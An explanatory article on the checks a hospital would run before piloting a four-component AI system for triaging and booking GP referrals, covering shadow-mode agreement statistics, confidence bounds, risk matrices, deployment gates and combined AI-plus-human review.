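# Checks before a pilot of a multi-component AI system: shadow-mode agreement, safety mechanisms and sign-off

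## What is decided before a pilot starts

A pilot is the first use of a new system on real work. The organisation running it limits the system's volume, users or authority, but within those limits the outputs, including errors, have real effects, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the pilot may start. This decision is harder for a multi-component AI system, in which separately built parts pass their outputs to one another, than for a single model, because good test results for every part do not establish how the whole system will behave.

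The example throughout is a hypothetical hospital with a new four-component system for handling general practitioners' referrals to its specialists. One component extracts the relevant facts from the referral letter, one assigns an urgency, one books the appointment, and one checks the result. So far the system has shadowed 2,000 referrals. It processed each letter as it arrived and logged its proposed urgency and booking, while staff dealt with the same patient in the usual way. Nothing in the log reached a patient. The hospital now wants to start a pilot.

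### Where the pilot comes in the sequence

Developers usually introduce a multi-component AI system in stages. They begin with offline tests on stored cases with known answers. They then run a simulation, in which the components interact with each other and with an artificial environment, such as a made-up clinic calendar. In shadow mode, known in medicine as a silent trial, the system then runs on live inputs, but its outputs are only recorded. The pilot follows, then wider use if it goes well.

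Different fields divide the sequence into different stages. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, lists six: offline evaluation, stress tests in a simulator, replay in a digital twin (a detailed software copy of the real installation), shadow mode beside the existing controller, a small live release known as a canary, and full deployment once the team has tested monitoring and rollback. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe four stages for organisations that run several AI agents (language models that plan and act through software tools): simulation, isolated sandbox tests, pilot and monitored full deployment. They include no separate shadow stage. A medical review, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*,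 includes a silent stage but no simulation. Its stages are development on past patients, validation at other places and times, silent observation, small live studies with clinicians, a randomised trial and surveillance in ordinary use. In all three sequences, exposure to harm increases only as evidence accumulates.

Offline results sometimes fail to carry over to live work, which is a reason to keep the middle steps. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a blockage of the kidney, in infants. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), its score fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when it ran silently on new patients. Clinicians never saw the predictions, so the drop did not affect treatment. The team found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had shifted.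 After corrections, the score recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

What one component does can depend on everything the others have sent it so far, and single test inputs do not reproduce that history. Reid and colleagues therefore treat simulation as the main tool before deployment, but they warn that simplified environments hide problems and that rare failures may never occur in ordinary runs. To allow for the simplified environments, they suggest multiplying the fraction *p* of simulated runs that fail by a safety factor *n*, and planning for a failure rate of *p* × *n* in real use. The less one trusts the simulation, the larger *n* should be. A 1% failure rate and a factor of 3 would mean planning for 3%. Since *n* is chosen by judgement, the result should be treated as a margin of caution rather than a measurement.

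There is also a trade-off between fair comparison and realism. In *CARE* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents, developers freeze the simulation test so that every candidate version faces the same cases, inspect the resulting conversations offline, and only then compare the candidate with the existing version online. Frozen cases make versions comparable but, unlike shadow mode, they do not follow changes in the traffic. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes this as an advantage of shadow mode, since live data carry the real mix of cases and the real workflow. The guide also requires developers to document stress tests on difficult inputs, such as scans with severe metal artefacts, before they go further.

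### What changes when the outputs take effect

Bista calls shadow mode passive and live testing active. If the system rates a patient's case as less urgent than it is, the error is only recorded in the hospital's log during shadow mode, but in the pilot she gets a later appointment than she needs.

Other effects also begin at that moment, and the 2,000 referrals provide no information about them. Unlike the system's proposed bookings, real ones fill slots in the calendar, leaving fewer for the next patient. Staff also begin to see the outputs and may come to rely on them too much, a tendency called automation bias. A clerk who catches errors when she works from the letter may catch fewer when the screen already shows an answer.

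The hospital needs more evidence when the effects are harder to undo. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI for gallbladder surgery, says that the closer an output comes to an irreversible surgical action, the stronger the evidence should be. Effects in game search are much easier to undo. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) describes a one-week shadow test on live traffic, in which the new model answered half of all requests in under 200 milliseconds and 99% in under 400, with no failures. The search system then used one of the model's outputs, extra search queries, for 10% of traffic, and the rest of the pipeline stayed the same. In a four-day comparison with another 10% of traffic, the paper's measure of plays per user was 0.34%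 higher with the extra queries.

A bad search result wastes a few seconds of a player's time, so the hospital should not use that timetable for referrals. But the narrow start is worth copying. The hospital could let the letter-reading component fill in a form while staff still assign the urgency and book the appointment.

Nor does the number 2,000 settle much on its own. *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts a framework for surgical innovation to AI, warns against inferring maturity from patient counts, because an algorithm can have millions of past observations behind it and no evidence from live use. Shadowed referrals are better than stored ones, but their worth still depends on which clinics they came from and how many urgent cases they include. (How closely the system must agree with staff, and how sure the hospital can be of that figure from a sample, is a matter of statistics.)

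Permission to start a pilot covers only that pilot, and even a successful pilot may not show that the system is ready for full use. Reid and colleagues point out that pilots often involve closer human oversight than the organisation intends for full use, which can mask coordination problems that appear when oversight is reduced. If a clerk reads every booking during the pilot, the results are weak evidence of how the system would work without the clerk.

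### The terms of the decision

A *component* is any separately built part whose output another part uses, such as a model, an agent, a rule-based checker or a tool. The *reference decision* is the human or existing-process decision with which the hospital compares the system's output, in this case the urgency that staff assigned and the appointment they booked. The reference decision may itself be wrong. The *operating scope* states what the system may do, for whom, at what volume and under what human review. Approval requires a defined scope because a pilot on routine referrals to one clinic is a different proposal from a pilot on every letter the hospital receives.

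Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode, which is how something goes wrong, from a risk, which also includes how likely the failure is and how bad its consequences would be. They follow ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, which divides the work into identifying what could happen, analysing how likely and how harmful it is, and evaluating whether the organisation can accept it. Their guide covers only the first two steps because evaluation depends too much on the particular use. Deciding whether to start a pilot is an evaluation, so the hospital cannot get the answer from general guidance.

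*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if it happened. *Likelihood* is how probable the harm is within the pilot's proposed scope. Organisations commonly plot the two on a grid, with bands expressed in words or numbers. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, for example, a likelihood may be "remote" or a range such as one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 per year at one site. Bands expressed in words need definitions. According to the New Zealand Government's *Using risk scales and matrices*, "high", "medium" and "low" alone do not let people rate a risk accurately or let a reader see why it got its rating. The guidance also says that senior management should approve the scales.

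The grid below comes from a clinical safety report for the *Core Information Standard* of England's National Health Service (NHS). The columns show severity, the rows show likelihood, and the cells that count as high are in bold.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | **4** | **4** | **5** | **5** |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | **4** | **5** |
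| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | **4** |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | **4** |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Ratings of 4 and 5 are unacceptable under the standard, and the organisation must eliminate or control the risk. A rating of 3 is undesirable, and the organisation may accept it only when further reduction is impractical. "Major" covers the death of one patient, and "catastrophic" covers the deaths of several.

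A risk can have high severity without a high rating. For example, a misread letter could delay a cancer diagnosis and lead to one death. That risk is rated 3 at medium or low likelihood and 2 at very low likelihood, which puts it outside the bold cells. It still counts as high-severity if the term covers everything in the two right-hand columns. A rule that stops the pilot for high-severity risks will therefore stop it for some risks that a rule based on the bold cells would allow.

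*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after counting the mitigations the hospital has shown to work. A safeguard that exists only in the project plan does not count. If no measure has been shown to reduce the residual risk to the accepted level, the risk is *unmitigated*, even if everyone understands it well.

An *emergent risk* comes from the interaction of components and does not appear in tests of each one alone. Reid and colleagues write that safe agents do not guarantee a safe collection of agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites research that reaches the same conclusion for systems that no attacker has compromised. The hospital's system could fail in this way even if every component met its own specification. Suppose a letter does not mention how long the patient has had a symptom, so the reading component correctly leaves that field empty.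 The urgency component treats an empty field as a sign that nothing has changed recently and assigns a routine appointment. The checker reads the same fields and finds no inconsistency.

The hospital at least controls all four components. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this singular governance and contrasts it with arrangements in which agents from different organisations interact and no single organisation controls them all.

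### Five checks and one gate

Before the pilot, the hospital would carry out five checks:

1. The system agrees with the reference decisions in shadow mode often enough, allowing for the uncertainty of the sample.
2. Its safety mechanisms, such as stop switches, limits, human review and rollback, work when someone tests them with known unsafe cases.
3. Tests of the whole system have looked for emergent risks between the components.
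4. Named people in several roles have each recorded their approval for the part of the decision they answer for.
5. No high-severity risk remains unmitigated.

No common standard defines these five checks as a set. They come from several fields, including statistics, medicine, software engineering and risk management, and even the individual checks are unsettled. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds that silent evaluation still varies in method and is not yet standardised. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find no widely accepted measure of when an agent has been tested enough. Their deployment checklist overlaps with the five checks. It includes acceptance criteria, an end-to-end test in a copy of the working environment, human oversight and rollback, but sets no thresholds.

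The law requires some of these checks. In England, AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* says that developers must assess the risks of a digital technology under a standard called DCB0129, and adopters must do so under DCB0160. For systems that connect to the national referral service, the NHS's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements* likewise holds both the supplier and the organisation that uses the system responsible. The hospital therefore could not leave risk assessment to a vendor. These standards apply to health IT generally and are under review. The page for NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) gave 11 September 2026 as the closing date for a consultation on improving them.

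The results of the checks are combined at a *gate*, a decision point that a project may pass only if it meets stated conditions. One way to build a gate is to add up scores. If each of the five checks is worth up to 20 points and the pass mark is 75, a system that scores 19, 18, 18 and 20 on the first four passes with a zero on the last. The hospital would then start its pilot with a known, serious and unmitigated risk because the paperwork and the agreement rate were good. The other way is to set a minimum for each check, so that a system with scores *s*₁ to *s*₅ passes only if each score reaches its own minimum, *t*₁ to *t*₅. Bista's deployment gate works this way, and requires offline tests, stress tests, shadow comparison and a canary before the system may act on the real installation unsupervised. In one worked example, the predicted risk must stay below a threshold for 48 hours of replay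 before the canary can begin.

If a system must pass five independent checks, and each wrongly fails a sound system 5% of the time, the gate will wrongly stop a sound system about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). This is a reason to keep the conditions few and reserve them for matters that should stop a pilot. It is a weaker reason to return to adding up scores, because a stopped pilot can be proposed again in a smaller form. The hospital might take suspected cancer referrals out of the operating scope, or keep the booking component in shadow mode, and bring the reduced proposal to the same gate.

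## Statistical theory of shadow-mode agreement

The first of the hospital's five checks compares the system with the reference decisions. For urgency, the log of 2,000 shadowed referrals comes down to four counts:

| | Clinicians: urgent | Clinicians: routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: urgent | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| System: routine | 40 | 1,880 | 1,920 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The two answers match in 1,940 referrals, so the agreement rate is 97%. But the system marks 40 of the 100 urgent patients as routine. A hospital that looked only at the agreement rate could start a pilot in which two in five urgent patients wait too long.

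### Agreement, kappa and rare cases

Routine referrals make up 95% of the log, so a program that answered "routine" to every letter would agree with the clinicians 95% of the time and miss every urgent patient. The hospital's system agrees with them two percentage points more often than that program would. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), which concerns people who label the same items, traces high agreement of this kind to shared negatives. Two people who both leave a label off count as agreeing, so when the label is rare, their overall agreement rate can be high even if they seldom apply it to the same items.

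Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for agreement by chance. Its formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if the two sides answered independently, each keeping its own overall proportions. The clinicians marked 5% of referrals urgent and the system marked 4%. Independent answers would match in 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.4% of cases, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.65. For the program that always answers "routine", observed and expected agreement are both 95%, and kappa is 0.

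Kappa therefore exposes the useless program, but it does much less to expose the missed patients. On a common scale by Landis and Koch, which *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) sets out, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement. The hospital's system falls in that band. So would a more cautious system that missed 10 urgent patients and marked 50 routine ones urgent:

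| System | Urgent missed | Routine marked urgent | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "routine" | 100 of 100 | 0 of 1,900 | 95% | 0 | 0.95 |
| The hospital's system | 40 of 100 | 20 of 1,900 | 97% | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| More cautious system | 10 of 100 | 50 of 1,900 | 97% | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The last column gives Gwet's AC1, which some researchers prefer to kappa because kappa can be very low despite high agreement when one answer dominates. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, ratings on one scale matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0 in samples where one of two annotators gave the dominant answer every time. AC1 avoids this problem by using a different chance term, *p*ₑ = 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q*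 is the average share of urgent answers. On the hospital's data, though, AC1 brings back the original problem, since the program that misses every urgent patient scores 0.95.

Statisticians disagree about whether kappa is at fault for the collapse. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) recounts Gwet's objection that *p*ₑ is calculated as if raters assigned every rating at random. Kraemer and colleagues answer that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike. Kraemer's point is more useful for a decision about a pilot, because a log with few urgent cases holds little evidence about them, whichever coefficient is used.

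The hospital should instead set separate limits on the share of urgent referrals that the system marks routine (now 40%) and the share of routine referrals that it marks urgent (now about 1%). The first error delays care for a sick patient, while the second uses an early appointment that someone else may have needed more. *Multi-Label Agreement* also advises looking at positive and negative agreement separately. Here, positive agreement is 2 × 60 / (100 + 80) = 67%, and negative agreement is 2 × 1,880 / (1,900 + 1,920) = 98%. A satellite-mapping study, *A Dual-Track Curation-and-Classification Framework for Resolving Ground-Truth Label Noise* (2026), finds precision and recall more informative than kappa for estimating wheat area. For the hospital, recall is the 60% of urgent referrals that the system caught, and precision is the 75% of the system's urgent marks that matched the clinicians'.

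### How many cases are enough

Another 2,000 referrals would have given somewhat different counts, so the hospital should compare its bar with a lower confidence bound rather than with the observed rate. Suppose the system is right in *k* of *n* independent cases. The exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the true rate *L* at which a result of *k* or more would have a probability of exactly 5%:

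Σ C(*n*, *i*) *L*ⁱ (1 − *L*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

If the true rate were any lower, such a good result would be rarer still. When the system makes no errors, *k* equals *n* and the equation shrinks to *L*ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the following sample sizes at one-sided 95% confidence:

| Cases, all correct | True rate that the sample supports |
|---|---|
| 29 | at least 90% |
| 59 | at least 95% |
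| 299 | at least 99% |

*AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, proves that requiring the lower confidence bound to exceed the threshold limits wrong passes. An agent whose true rate is below the threshold can pass only if the bound is above that true rate, which happens at most 5% of the time with a valid 95% bound.

As a shortcut, if a sample of size *n* has no failures, the failure rate is probably no higher than 3/*n*. The 3 comes from ln(1/0.05). *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this shortcut to calculate that a target of one failure in a billion runs requires about three billion runs without a failure.

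The number *n* must count only cases in which the error could have happened. A routine referral cannot be a missed urgent one, so only urgent referrals count here. To show that the system misses at most 1% of them, the hospital needs 299 urgent referrals without a miss. At a prevalence of 5% (the share of referrals that are urgent), that takes about 5,980 referrals. The existing log has 100 urgent referrals. Even if the system had caught all of them, the hospital could claim only that the miss rate is at most about 3%. The system missed 40, so the true rate could be as high as 49%. Overall agreement matters least, but the log is large enough to estimate it precisely, and the hospital can say with equal confidence that it is at least 96.3%.

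Each miss raises the number of cases needed. For the same 1% limit, the hospital would need 473 urgent cases (about 9,500 referrals) if it saw one miss and 628 (about 12,600 referrals) if it saw two. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies in simulation, shows a similar increase. For a 5% limit on the failure rate at 90% confidence, it requires 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

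Some good systems will also fail a strict test. Suppose the true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit. The chance of 299 urgent cases without a miss is 0.995²⁹⁹, or 22%, so the system would fail nearly four times in five. A system with a true rate of 0.1% would pass about 74% of the time. Failing the test therefore does not show that a system is unsafe, and a hospital that expects a few misses should plan a larger sample from the outset.

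The hospital cannot keep extending the run until the result looks good. If staff recalculate the bound every week and stop the first time it meets the required level, the probability of a wrong pass rises above 5%, because the system gets many chances to pass by luck. The hospital can either fix the sample size beforehand or use an anytime-valid bound, which stays correct however often staff check it. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses the second method and finds that it needs only modestly more runs.

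*MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), on choosing between AI workflows, also recommends writing down the acceptance criteria before testing and breaking the results down by kind of work, because an average can hide harm in one kind. This breakdown would leave the hospital with fewer cases in each group. If its 100 urgent referrals came equally from five specialties, each would have 20, and 20 cases without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 14%. The hospital could restrict the first pilot to the one or two specialties with enough cases.

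All these figures assume independent cases. Letters from the same practice often share a template and a writer, so a system that misreads one may misread the rest. A common approximation divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases per practice and *r* is the correlation between them. If 299 urgent letters came from practices that sent about ten each, with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 157 independent letters, and the limit would be 1.9% rather than 1%.

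A large sample also doesn't help if it differs from the cases the system will meet in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives three conditions. The sample must be large enough, its inputs must resemble those in real use, and the system must also succeed on items outside the test. Kaur works at a security vendor's laboratory and writes about attempts to provoke harmful output from AI models, but her conditions apply equally to referrals. The hospital would break the second condition if it ran shadow mode in summer and the pilot in a winter flu season. It would break the third if the developers had adjusted the system to the same 2,000 letters they then used to report its score.

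Kaur also shows that a clean result may do little to distinguish between two low error rates. In her calculation, 138 clean trials halve the odds that the true rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, and 458 cut them to a tenth. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean trials multiply the odds by only 0.77. Passively counting ordinary cases soon becomes impractical for very rare errors, which is one reason the hospital also tests its safeguards with planted unsafe cases.

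### Component scores and the whole system

The hospital's vendor might report that the reading, urgency and booking components each handle 97% of referrals correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.97³ ≈ 91% of referrals. Over 2,000 referrals, about 175 would have at least one error, compared with 60 if there were only one component.

However, the errors may well overlap. If all three components fail on the same badly scanned letters, the whole system could still be right in 97% of cases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple mathematical example. A hidden condition holds with probability *r*, and every step succeeds if it holds and fails otherwise. Each step tested alone then succeeds with probability *r*, but two steps in a row also succeed with probability *r*, not *r*². Component scores of 97% could therefore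 mean anything from 91% to 97% for the whole system, and the hospital has to check complete referrals to find the actual figure.

Overlap between errors helps the three working components but weakens the checker. Suppose the checker catches 90% of wrong urgencies in a general test. It may still catch hardly any of the 40 missed urgent cases, instead of the 36 that rate implies, if most of them come from the empty field in the earlier example, which misleads the checker too. Different models' errors are often correlated in this way.

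*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) presents a framework that gives credit to two controls in series only if someone has tested them end to end or measured the second control on the cases that got past the first. A rate for the second control measured on all cases earns no credit. Srivastava demonstrates the framework on synthetic examples and describes its thresholds as prototype policy, but the rule follows from elementary probability. The share of errors that get past both controls equals the share that get past the first, multiplied by the share of those that get past the second.

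The 97% figures may also fail to hold in the assembled system. Testers often give a component prepared inputs, such as a tidy list of facts that a clinician has taken from the letter. In use, the urgency component would read the reading component's output, with its abbreviations and gaps. Applying the test results to the assembled system therefore requires assuming that success rates measured from prepared states also bound the rates in states the system reaches by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the "transport assumption" and point out that testing from prepared states does not check it.

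The difference grows when a system takes many steps and each depends on earlier ones. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, explains that an early mistake changes the situations the agent faces later, which makes further errors more likely. A test that restores the correct human-made state before every step removes this effect. It estimates how often the system errs after a perfect history, which a live system seldom has for long.

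Experiments on language models support the concern. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) had models carry out long series of simple steps and found that they made more errors when they could see their own earlier errors. Telling the models to check their work did not fully correct this. Keeping only the most recent turns in view helped considerably, but that works only where later steps do not need the older information. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarizes these results, adds that the effect disappeared when the models reasoned at length before answering. It also found that a simple counter, which the model wrote out and read back at each step, remained reliable where a running sum in the earlier experiments had failed. The size of the effect thus depends on the model and the task, so the hospital would have to measure it on its own system.

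Shadow mode captures only some of the ways a system's errors affect its later inputs. If the components run together, the urgency component receives the reading component's real output, including its errors. But the booking component still uses a calendar filled with appointments that staff made, so even in an end-to-end shadow run, every new referral starts from a state that humans produced. This matters a great deal for booking but hardly at all for urgency, where each letter arrives independently of what the system did with the last one.

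One remedy is to let the system fill a second calendar with its own proposed bookings during the shadow run. Staff could then see whether early appointments run out by the third week. They would still have to guess how patients would have responded to appointments they were never offered, so some uncertainty about booking would remain until the pilot.

### When the reference decision is wrong

The calculations so far have treated the clinicians' answer as correct. But two experienced clinicians will sometimes give the same letter different urgencies, and a busy one may make a mistake. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording work that people and AI agents share, warns against automatically treating a human correction as ground truth, because reviewers can be inconsistent, biased, rushed or bound by local habit.

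Clinicians' errors limit how often an accurate system can agree with them. If clinicians assign the wrong urgency to 5% of referral letters, a perfect system would agree with them 95% of the time and fail a 97% bar. A flawed system that copied the clinicians' mistakes would score higher. Before the hospital sets a bar, it should have a second clinician assess a sample of the letters without seeing the first clinician's answers. If the two clinicians agree on 96% of letters and the system agrees with one of them on 97%, the overall rate cannot reveal a problem with the system.

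Disagreements between the system and staff need adjudication for the same reason. The annotators in *Move Fast and Mend Things* first judged each item independently, then settled their differences by consensus to produce a reference set. The hospital could have two senior clinicians do this for its 60 disagreements. They should see the letter and the two proposed urgencies but not which came from the system, since knowing this may lead them to favour their colleague or defer to the machine.

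Reviewing only the disagreements, however, would make the system look better than it is. Suppose the panel decides that 10 of the 40 apparent misses were routine and 5 of the 20 apparent false alarms were urgent. The system has then missed 30 of 95 urgent patients, and its miss rate falls from 40% to 32%. But the panel has not reviewed the 1,880 referrals that the system and the clinicians both called routine. If 1% of those were urgent, both missed about 19 more patients, and the system's miss rate would be 49 out of 114, or 43%.

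So the panel should also assess a random sample of the agreements. If it finds no urgent case among 299 letters that both sides called routine, the hospital can say that at most 1% of such letters are urgent, although this log could still contain up to 19 hidden misses. Adjudication cannot remove all doubt about the right answer, but it does show whether the disagreements are mostly system errors, staff errors, or letters too vague for anyone to rate. If a letter is too vague, staff need to phone the general practitioner, because a better model would not resolve it.

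### READY: a test of the system together with its reviewers

In the pilot, staff could review the referrals the system is least sure about. The hospital would then need to test the system and staff review together. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a worked procedure for this and applies it to 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audit cases. In each case, a system reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The system gives one of four verdicts, including two kinds of "cannot tell", and states its confidence.

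Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the system once on every case. Record whether the verdict matches the reference and how confident the system claims to be.
2. Split the cases at random into a development half and a held-out half, here 375 each.
3. On the development half, try different confidence thresholds. The process accepts verdicts at or above the threshold and sends the rest to a human. Choose the threshold that needs the least human review while reaching the target plus a safety margin.
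4. Freeze that review policy.
5. Apply it to the held-out half, calculate a lower confidence bound on the reliability of the combined process, and pass the policy only if the bound reaches the target.

If the policy fails, nobody may adjust it and try again on the same held-out cases. Any change requires new ones.

The reliability of the combined process is *R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*, where *c* is the share of verdicts accepted without review, *a* is how often those are right, and *h* is how often reviewed cases end up right. Chatrath and colleagues set the target at 76%, the margin at 5 percentage points and *h* at 90%. In the held-out half, the policy for Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 264 verdicts, of which about 221 were right according to the published rates, and sent 111 to review. That gives *R* = (221 + 0.9 × 111) / 375, or about 85.6%. The exact lower bound on the success rate of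 the accepted verdicts is about 79.5%. Using that bound instead of the observed rate lowers *R* to 82.6%, which is still above the target.

The main finding is that two systems a leaderboard would rank as equals differed in how often they sent verdicts to a human. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the development cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. On the held-out cases, GPT-5.4's policy sent 39.2% of verdicts to a human and Sonnet 5's sent 29.6%. The paper attributes the gap to Sonnet 5's stated confidence, which separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

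Using a lower bound also changed one result. A third system, GLM-5.2, needed review for only 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%, below the target. The safety margin mattered more. A threshold that barely reaches the target on the cases used to choose it will often fall short on new ones. Across all systems and a range of targets, 95% of policies passed with the margin and only 46% without it.

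The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 is less solid because it depends on a 90% success rate for human review, which READY states is an assumption, not a measurement. With perfect reviewers, the review shares would be almost equal, at 27.2% for GPT-5.4 and 25.6% for Sonnet 5. With an 80% success rate, they would be 68.8% and 41.6%. The hospital should also be wary of assuming a constant rate, because the referrals that go to review are likely to be the hard ones. READY reports the lowest reviewer success rate at which a policy still passes, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. This is useful because a hospital could check its own reviewers against it.

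The review share at a single target is also a noisy measure, as the authors acknowledge. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better, yet its policy needed review for 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Qwen stated only certain confidence values, so the nearest workable threshold overshot the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the extreme case, used five values and met the target by sending every case to a human. The authors also applied a stricter criterion, which counted a verdict as correct only if the process behind it was also sound. Their text says that neither GPT-5.4 nor Sonnet 5 could be deployed under this criterion, but their table shows both passing, with 46.9% and 41.6% of cases reviewed.

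Most of the paper's authors work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers and would benefit commercially if customers saw a need for such tests. The results also come from one task. But choosing on one set of cases and testing on another is standard statistical practice, regardless of who proposes it.

To use READY, the hospital would have to change what it counts. The audit study treats all wrong verdicts alike, so 76% reliability on referrals could again hide missed urgent patients. READY allows an extra limit on severe failures, which the hospital could set as a maximum miss rate. Splitting its log in half would then leave 50 urgent cases for the final test. If the process caught all 50, the hospital could claim a miss rate below about 6%. The hospital would need a longer shadow run to both choose a review policy and prove a strict limit.

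### The case for a universal number

CHAP, the draft standard by Shahid and colleagues, defines a formal promotion from shadow mode to trial mode, in which people review every output, and another from trial mode to production. For each promotion, it recommends collecting evidence that includes the rate of agreement with human decisions, the rates of overrides, abstentions and incidents, policy violations, cost, delay, and whether performance is stable across shifts, teams and data conditions. It prescribes no thresholds, on the grounds that they depend on the field. Its illustrative algorithm requires zero critical incidents and zero policy violations, but leaves the minimum number of tasks and the other limits to the operator. A count of zero is weak evidence when there are few tasks, since the true incident rate could still be 5% after 59 tasks without an incident.

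Fixing one agreement rate for everyone would be a poor solution to three real problems, though there is a reasonable case for it. A team that sets its own bar may lower it after seeing the results, especially when a launch date is near. Writing down the bar before the shadow run prevents this. A common figure would let buyers compare vendors, but the two nearly tied systems in the READY study show that a buyer may learn little from one accuracy figure about the human work a system will require. A common figure would also help a small clinic that has no statistician, although that clinic would be the least likely to notice when the figure did not fit its data.

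A universal threshold of 95% agreement would admit a program that labels every referral routine, since only about 5% are urgent. In a specialty where clinicians agree with each other on only 90% of letters, it could also exclude a system that is better than any of them. A universal limit on the rate of missed urgent cases would work better, but it would ignore volume. If 1% of urgent cases are missed, the expected number of delayed patients is 0.25 in a pilot of 500 referrals, about 25 of them urgent, and 10 across 20,000 referrals.

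It makes more sense for the hospital to work backwards from the harm. It would decide how many delayed urgent patients it could accept over the whole pilot, allowing for any human review it has shown to work, and divide by the number of urgent referrals it expects. This gives the highest miss rate it can allow, which determines how many urgent cases it must shadow. If it can't shadow that many, it can shrink the pilot. All organisations could share this method, a confidence level and a duty to report each type of error separately. A professional body might also set a number for one narrow task, such as suspected skin cancer referrals, once it had defined "urgent" and decided how to settle disputes. Pooling data from many hospitals would make the sample sizes realistic. The hospital doesn't need this precision at its current miss rate of 40%, and its urgency component should stay in shadow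 mode or work only under full human review.

Whatever the threshold for passing, a pass applies only to the version of the system that was tested and the way it was used in the test. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer services, calls for revoking promotion from shadow mode after a material change in the evidence, the interface or the operating conditions. Chatrath and colleagues likewise require a new run after a material change to the agent, its tools or the population of cases. If the vendor replaces the language model inside the urgency component a week before the pilot, the hospital has to restart its count of urgent cases from zero.

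## Shadow runs observed in practice

The sample sizes above assume that a hospital can collect a clean log of cases and compare it with sound reference decisions. Published shadow runs show several ways that assumption fails and also reveal faults that no offline test would have found.

### What medical silent trials measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) covers 75 articles published between 2015 and 2025, selected from 891 found in three databases. The great majority reported technical scores, such as how well a model ranks patients, its precision and its recall. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians at the site had established about the same patients, and those that did varied widely in thoroughness. The articles also gave less attention to how staff would work with the tool or what patients thought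 of it.

The missing clinical check would directly affect the referral log. Suppose a nurse phones a practice, learns that a patient is getting worse and brings the appointment forward, but nobody corrects the urgency on the record. If the system marked that patient urgent, the log would count this as a false alarm. A score calculated from the database alone won't show the problem, so someone has to check with the ward or clinic.

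Tikhomirov and colleagues found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial in healthcare, and the articles they reviewed used different names for these trials and gave different reasons for running them. Two vendors could therefore both tell a hospital that their silent trial succeeded and mean different things.

An international group called CANAIRI (Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials) is developing such guidance. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent trial as a way to collect local evidence on more than accuracy. A hospital can also use the trial to choose the thresholds at which the system calls a case high-risk, and to check whether the system fits into existing work, keeps data secure and serves local patient groups equally well. The hospital in the example could learn whether the reading component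 opens every kind of file that practices send. It would have to plan this check, because an agreement rate leaves out any letter the system failed to open.

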